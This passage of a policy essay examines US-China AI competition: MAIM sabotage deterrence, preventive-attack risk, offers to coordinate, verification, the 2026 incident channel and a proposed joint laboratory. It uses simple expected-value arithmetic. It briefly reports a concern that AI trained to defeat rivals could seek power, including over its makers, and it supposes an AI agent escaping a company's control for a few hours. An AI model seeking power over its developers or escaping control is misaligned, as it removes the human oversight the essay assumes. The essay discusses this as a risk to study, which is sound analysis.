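By these estimates, Washington backs down in three cases for every two in which China attacks and Washington presses on. The estimates are one researcher's judgment, but even someone who thinks MAIM has a fair chance of restraining the United States should take the second outcome seriously.

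### How a sabotage threat could bring on an attack

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers avoided nuclear war because neither could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both to stay ready to strike first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in an earlier RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that governments would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, and they feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

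False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in any given month that a rival is making a dash for superintelligence, and that American analysts detect 90 percent of real dashes but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the months without one. Only about 15 percent of their alarms would be correct, so a president who ordered an attack after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that was not making a dash.

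The president might not be able to wait for better evidence. Mazarr points out that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to block an attack. Officials who believed this would have to act while still unsure. Kreps traces much of the danger to this uncertain period before AGI arrives.

The risk of preventive attack depends as much on what leaders believe about AI as on what they can detect. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash list the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find that the risk is high when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and highest when leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first.

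Yet MAIM depends on much the same beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it deters only leaders who think the other side sees advanced AI as decisive or catastrophic and would attack because of it. Chinese officials who regard AI as something like electricity have no reason to expect an American attack on a data center, or to plan one themselves. For MAIM to work, someone would have to persuade them that superintelligence is close and decisive, which is also the message of a race warning. MAIM might steady relations between two governments that already believed this, but it would be a poor reason to spread the belief.

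An essay from the Lowy Institute argues that no form of deterrence is likely to survive such beliefs. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but fear a rival's AGI more. A state that stayed out of the race would still face the shared risk of catastrophe and would give up its chance at the winner's prize, so each side's best move is to launch an unfinished system before the other can.

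The argument assumes that staying out does little to reduce the risk. Suppose victory is worth 10, defeat 5 and catastrophe 0, and each side has an even chance of winning a race. If a race between the two sides carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe and a lone project carries only 10 percent, joining is worth 3.75 on average and staying out is worth 4.5. But if leaders think defeat is nearly as bad as catastrophe, and worth only 1, joining is worth 2.75 and staying out 0.9. The essay is probably right about leaders who see defeat that way.

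Supporters of MAIM could answer the Lowy essay that sabotage removes the reward for racing ahead. The essay calls for states to restructure the game instead of trusting each other. A reliable way to stop any dash would do that, but an unreliable one would encourage each side to hurry before the other could interfere.

States might also carry out the sabotage instead of only threatening it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, even though their economies would grow most if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Jervis expected repeated rounds to help, but they may not if a state that falls behind in one round is weaker in the next.

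Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that states under MAIM would train their AI systems to police and defeat rivals. Such training could encourage the systems to seek power, including over their makers. But governments would probably train AI to serve their own interests anyway, and a slower race would leave more time to make it safe. They are unsure whether MAIM would raise or lower the overall risk, and whether states should adopt it.

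Some RAND researchers would rely less on threats and more on being able to survive a rival's actions. Mazarr wants the United States to keep pace in AI, spread out and protect its data centers, and prepare the country to function during an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it. Such preparations would alarm a frightened China less than a threat to bomb its data centers, and would also reduce what an aggressive China could gain by attacking.

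Resilience would not help much against a rival that suddenly became dominant. Mazarr thinks this is unlikely, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a country without superintelligence to the Aztecs facing the conquistadors. MAIM's dangers might be worth accepting if they are right, because a country that prepared only to absorb attacks could lose everything. But if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, MAIM would have two nuclear powers threaten war to prevent a sudden shift in power that was not going to happen.

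### Warning that AI endangers both sides

A government can also name AI itself as the danger. In the spiral model, this should ease fear, because each side can see that the other has a selfish reason to hold back. In the deterrence model, an expansionist state hopes the warning will slow its rival and carries on. In RAND's model of sabotage, cooperation may become possible once both countries take account of the dangers they share. But leaders who hear that AI is powerful enough to destroy everyone can also conclude that it is worth having first. In another RAND model, the decision to accelerate depends on the perceived gain from being first and the perceived risks, and a warning can raise both. Suppose a leader values being first at 2 if no catastrophe occurs, counts a catastrophe as a loss of 20 and puts its chance at 5 percent. Going faster is then worth 0.9 on average. A warning that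 raises the estimated chance of catastrophe to 20 percent, and changes nothing else, lowers the value to −2.4, so the leader slows down. If the same warning also convinces the leader that being first is worth 10, the value rises to 4, and the leader speeds up despite the higher perceived risk.

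## Whether offers to coordinate calm the rivalry or invite exploitation

A government that fears both its rival and the technology might propose that the two sides hold talks, limit the riskiest work, or pause building more powerful systems. In the spiral model, such an offer calms a frightened rival, which then has less reason to race. In the deterrence model, an expansionist rival welcomes whatever slows the other side, continues its own work, and concludes that more pressure will bring more offers.

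### How an offer can backfire

A rival may take an offer as a sign of weakness. Before the presidential summit in Washington in September 2026, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was getting ahead. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. Yet they expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. Anyone in Beijing who agreed with them would have seen the United States as weaker but no less hostile.

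Americans can be just as suspicious of Chinese offers. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Washington think tank CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* that Xi's talk of "strategic stability" seemed meant to prolong the trade truce and give China more time. CSIS was describing the whole relationship, not just AI, but time is especially useful to a country building its own chip industry. China would want that time even if it sought only security.

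When the side that is ahead proposes a freeze, the other may see a trap. In 1912 and 1913 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed that Britain and Germany both stop building battleships for a year. Britain had the larger fleet and would have kept its lead. Germany did not agree. An American proposal to freeze AI would put China in Germany's position. Some Americans, in turn, already see Chinese support for limits as a trick to catch up.

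A failed agreement can also leave two governments worse off than if they had never made one. Suppose they promise to report serious AI incidents, and a Chinese company then loses control of an AI agent for a few hours. Chinese officials think the incident is too small to report. American officials learn of it weeks later from their spies and conclude that Beijing hid it. Without the promise, the Americans would have learned only that a Chinese company had an accident.

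### Montgomery's reassurance problem

The obvious way for a state to avoid suspicion is to make an offer that a hostile state would never make. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, explains that governments rarely do this because a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to prove that it wants only security. If the rival turns out to be an aggressor, the state is then less able to defend itself.

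Montgomery argues that a state can reveal its motives safely only if attack and defense look different and neither has the advantage. It can then replace offensive forces with defensive ones without becoming weaker, which an aggressor would not want to do. When attack has the advantage, a state that gives up offensive weapons is easy to attack. When defense has the advantage, even ambitious states build defenses, so building them proves little, and a peaceful state has to make very large concessions to stand out. On his account, reassurance is therefore no easier in the world Jervis considered the safest of his four, where defense has the advantage and looks different from attack.

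Montgomery's historical cases are the naval race between Britain and Germany, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control policies. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 1.2 million people, about a third, but he said that nuclear missiles would make up for the loss. Western officials could easily see the cuts as modernization. In December 1988 Gorbachev promised to cut 500,000 troops and to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. This offer was harder to dismiss because the Soviet Union would have needed those divisions to invade Western Europe.

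Concessions like Khrushchev's are easy to make in AI. A government could announce that a developer had canceled a large training run, while the developer used the same chips for another. Gorbachev's example is much harder to follow, because civilian and military AI look so alike that neither country has an obvious equivalent of a tank division to withdraw. A government could dismantle a computing cluster or let foreign inspectors into its best laboratory, but either step would expose it to a rival that meant harm. Kydd's model gives more reason for hope, because two security seekers in it can always find a first step of the right size, provided they agree on how much the step matters.

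### How sure a government needs to be

Officials have to decide whether to make or accept offers to coordinate before they know what the rival wants. If they are firm with a fearful rival, they provoke it and suffer a loss *S*, and if they coordinate with an expansionist one, it exploits them and they suffer a loss *E*. Let *x* be the chance that the rival is expansionist. The average loss is then (1 − *x*)*S* from firmness and *xE* from coordination, so firmness is better only when *x* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *E*).

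Suppose provoking a fearful rival does 3 units of harm and being exploited does 9. Firmness is then the better choice when the chance that China is expansionist exceeds 25 percent. An American official who puts that chance at 40 percent should therefore be firm, even though this official thinks China probably isn't expansionist. If safeguards reduce the harm of being exploited to 1, the threshold rises to 75 percent, and the same official should coordinate. So should a colleague who puts the chance at 70 percent. With good enough safeguards, the two officials can agree on a step even if they never agree about China's aims.

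The table below applies this rule to four steps, keeping the harm from provoking a fearful rival at 3. The figures are illustrative, and the order of the steps is more reliable than the numbers.

| Step | What an expansionist rival could gain | Cost of being exploited | Firmness is better only if the chance that the rival is expansionist exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A way to send misleading messages | 1/3 | 90% |
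| Shared safety findings | Knowledge of weaknesses in the other side's AI | 1 | 75% |
| Verified limits on AI development | A lead from cheating that inspectors miss | 3 | 50% |
| Pause without inspections | Months of progress while the other side stands still | 9 | 25% |

The harm from refusing also varies. A frightened China would probably be less alarmed if Washington refused to set up a hotline than if it rejected a serious plan for limits. If the harm from refusing the incident channel were only 1/3, the same as the harm from being exploited through it, the threshold would fall from 90 to 50 percent. Even a low-risk step therefore has to achieve something to be justified.

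Some steps, such as those that prevent accidents, help whatever the rival wants. If coordination brings a benefit *B* in every case, the threshold becomes (*S* + *B*)/(*S* + *E*). For shared safety findings, where *S* is 3 and *E* is 1, a benefit of 1 raises the threshold to 100 percent, so firmness is never better.

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du reach a similar conclusion without using algebra in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They argue that the United States can benefit from working with China on AI safety without trusting China, giving it access to the best American models, or slowing down. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyberattacks before they spread through third countries and shared software. The main drawback, they acknowledge, is that reporting a failure may show attackers where to strike.

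### Verification as a safeguard

Inspections reduce what a cheat can gain. Suppose the other side loses 9 if cheating on a pause goes undetected, but only 1 if it is detected promptly. If inspectors catch half of all cheating in time, the average loss is 5 and the threshold rises from 25 to about 38 percent. If they catch three quarters, the loss is 3 and the threshold is 50 percent. Imperfect inspections can therefore make a pause acceptable to some officials who would reject an unverified one, though not to those who are nearly certain that the rival is expansionist.

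Goldstein and Salib cite New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, as evidence that rivals can check on each other. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Goldstein and Salib expect the most powerful AI to need industrial facilities too large to hide. They also think the United States and China would need to watch only the best models, because these would matter most strategically.

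Inspectors could confirm that a developer had kept to a limit on computing power and still miss a better algorithm. Inspections also reveal where a country's most valuable facilities are and how they work, which would help a rival planning to sabotage them.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. A government that agrees to limits on AI therefore has to consider both how much a rival could hide while inspections continued and how much harm it could do if they stopped. The agreement is safer if each side can quickly resume the work it has limited, because then neither gains much by leaving.

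### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese diplomacy on AI has so far stuck to the less risky steps. Officials from the two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Two months later China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. A government can exploit talks in this way by demanding concessions on other issues in return for continuing them.

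At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It set a shared standard, but neither government could check that the other was keeping to it. Because the promise exposed neither side to danger, Montgomery's argument would suggest that it revealed little about what either wanted.

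The next agreement came in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks before the Washington summit candid and constructive. In those talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. At the summit the presidents agreed to the channel and to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

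CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Neither president offered to slow AI development, and an Al Jazeera report reposted by ChinaTechNews notes that both had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to do so (*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026)).

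### What the incident channel can do

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The original hotline, a teletype link set up in 1963, was clearly meant from the start for leaders to use in a nuclear crisis, but Washington and Beijing have not said publicly what counts as an AI incident. As late as November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

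A communication channel also does not guarantee that anyone will answer. China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

What the caller says also matters. Suppose that a Chinese AI agent breaks into an American network, and American analysts think an accident and an attack are equally likely. A call from Beijing to say that it was an accident should not change their minds, because an attacker would say the same. Information that lets the Americans shut the agent down would be better evidence. If Chinese officials would send it after 90 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of attacks, receiving it lowers the chance that this was an attack from 50 to 10 percent. The channel would therefore be most useful if the two governments agreed in advance on the technical details that an alert should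 contain.

Reporting failures to each other could become a modest test of intentions. If China reported an embarrassing failure that American spies would probably have missed, it would be giving up some secrecy and prestige to make both countries safer. A similar American report would be equally informative for Beijing. One report would not settle what either government wanted, but it would be better evidence than another promise to communicate.

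### Two accounts of the same agreements

The American and Chinese governments have described their agreements differently, as the table below shows. For September, it compares the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) with the list in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). For the presidents' November 19 meeting in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, it compares Bessent's description in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) with Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

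| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Terminology** | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Keeps the term "AI" |
| **Next exchange after September** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed | Agreed |
| **Human control, as described in November** | The presidents agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI to remain under human control; no mention of a military pledge |

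The names differ partly because of Trump's taste. He thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and he wants American documents to call all AI "super intelligence". But a Chinese analyst who read that Washington was investing in "super intelligence" might think it had decided to build AI that could dominate every rival, even if American officials only meant better office software.

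The two governments' accounts differ more seriously on military AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions" involving the technology, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A system that shot down incoming missiles on its own would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. If China deployed a missile defense system of this kind, American officials could accuse it of breaking a promise that does not appear in China's account of the meeting.

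The two sides also want different things from the dialogue. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. Chinese state media had described more formal aims. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported three of them (玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*):

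- a shared way to classify AI risks, including a definition of a major one
- rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't
- a wider discussion of AI governance in which more countries have a say

The proposed reporting rules would make the channel harder to ignore and help prevent disputes over incidents that one side considered too small to report. The third aim conflicts with American policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules again in Shenzhen. Beijing may want to include other countries because it is really concerned about shared risks, or because it hopes they would help it restrain the United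 States.

The announced results from November were modest. Beijing and Washington agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their overall relationship, and Bessent announced the pledge on military AI. On November 24, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next AI dialogue as set for that month. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be more demanding than exchanging good practices because it could lead to obligations for companies in both countries.

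These talks do not show which model is right. China kept talking even though Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A frightened government might have kept talking for reassurance, and an ambitious one because it gave up nothing by talking and wanted to protect the trade truce. Neither country has yet offered to restrict its AI in a way that would be worth exploiting by the other.

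### The case for a truce between close rivals

A truce would go much further than the talks so far. Goldstein and Salib argue that the closer two rivals are, the more they should want one. They propose a joint AI laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. If the laboratory remained the best in the world, both countries would get the most powerful AI at about the same time. Neither would then have to fear a sudden leap by the other, or attack to prevent one.

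Suppose that winning a race is worth 10, losing is worth −10 and a truce is worth 6. A country with an even chance of winning would average 0 from racing, so it should prefer a truce. It should race only if its chance of winning is above 80 percent. Two close rivals would therefore both accept a truce, while a country with a large lead would not.

This depends on both governments knowing that the race is close. American officials who believe they have an 85 percent chance of winning will race even if their real chance is 50 percent. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, which suggests that at least some American officials do not think the two countries are level.

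An expansionist government might also race at even odds. If Chinese leaders valued victory at 30 because they wanted to dominate, and the other values stayed the same, they would prefer a race whenever their chance of winning was above 40 percent. Goldstein and Salib's argument therefore depends on what each side wants, though it does not require either to be generous.

Goldstein and Salib concede that a leader has good reason to race harder if each gain makes the next one more valuable, as it might if AI began to speed up its own development. They reply that when rivals are level, early gains are worth little and the other side can match them. Critics could answer that extra effort is most likely to decide a contest when the competitors are level. Economists who study contests often find that people try hardest against an equal for this reason. So a close race, which makes a truce attractive,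 could also make secret cheating tempting.

The joint laboratory would not remove the temptation to cheat. Each government would worry that the other was keeping its best researchers and ideas for a secret project at home. A government that did this would have its own work as well as everything the laboratory had learned. The proposal is therefore among the riskiest steps, along with an unverified pause, unless inspectors could also watch large AI projects outside the laboratory.

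A truce in a close race would also require better inspections. Suppose a secret project could gain nine months before inspectors found it. A country that had been two years ahead would still be ahead, but one that had been level would be nine months behind. The United States would therefore be safer making a truce while it was well ahead, but it would also have the least reason to want one then.
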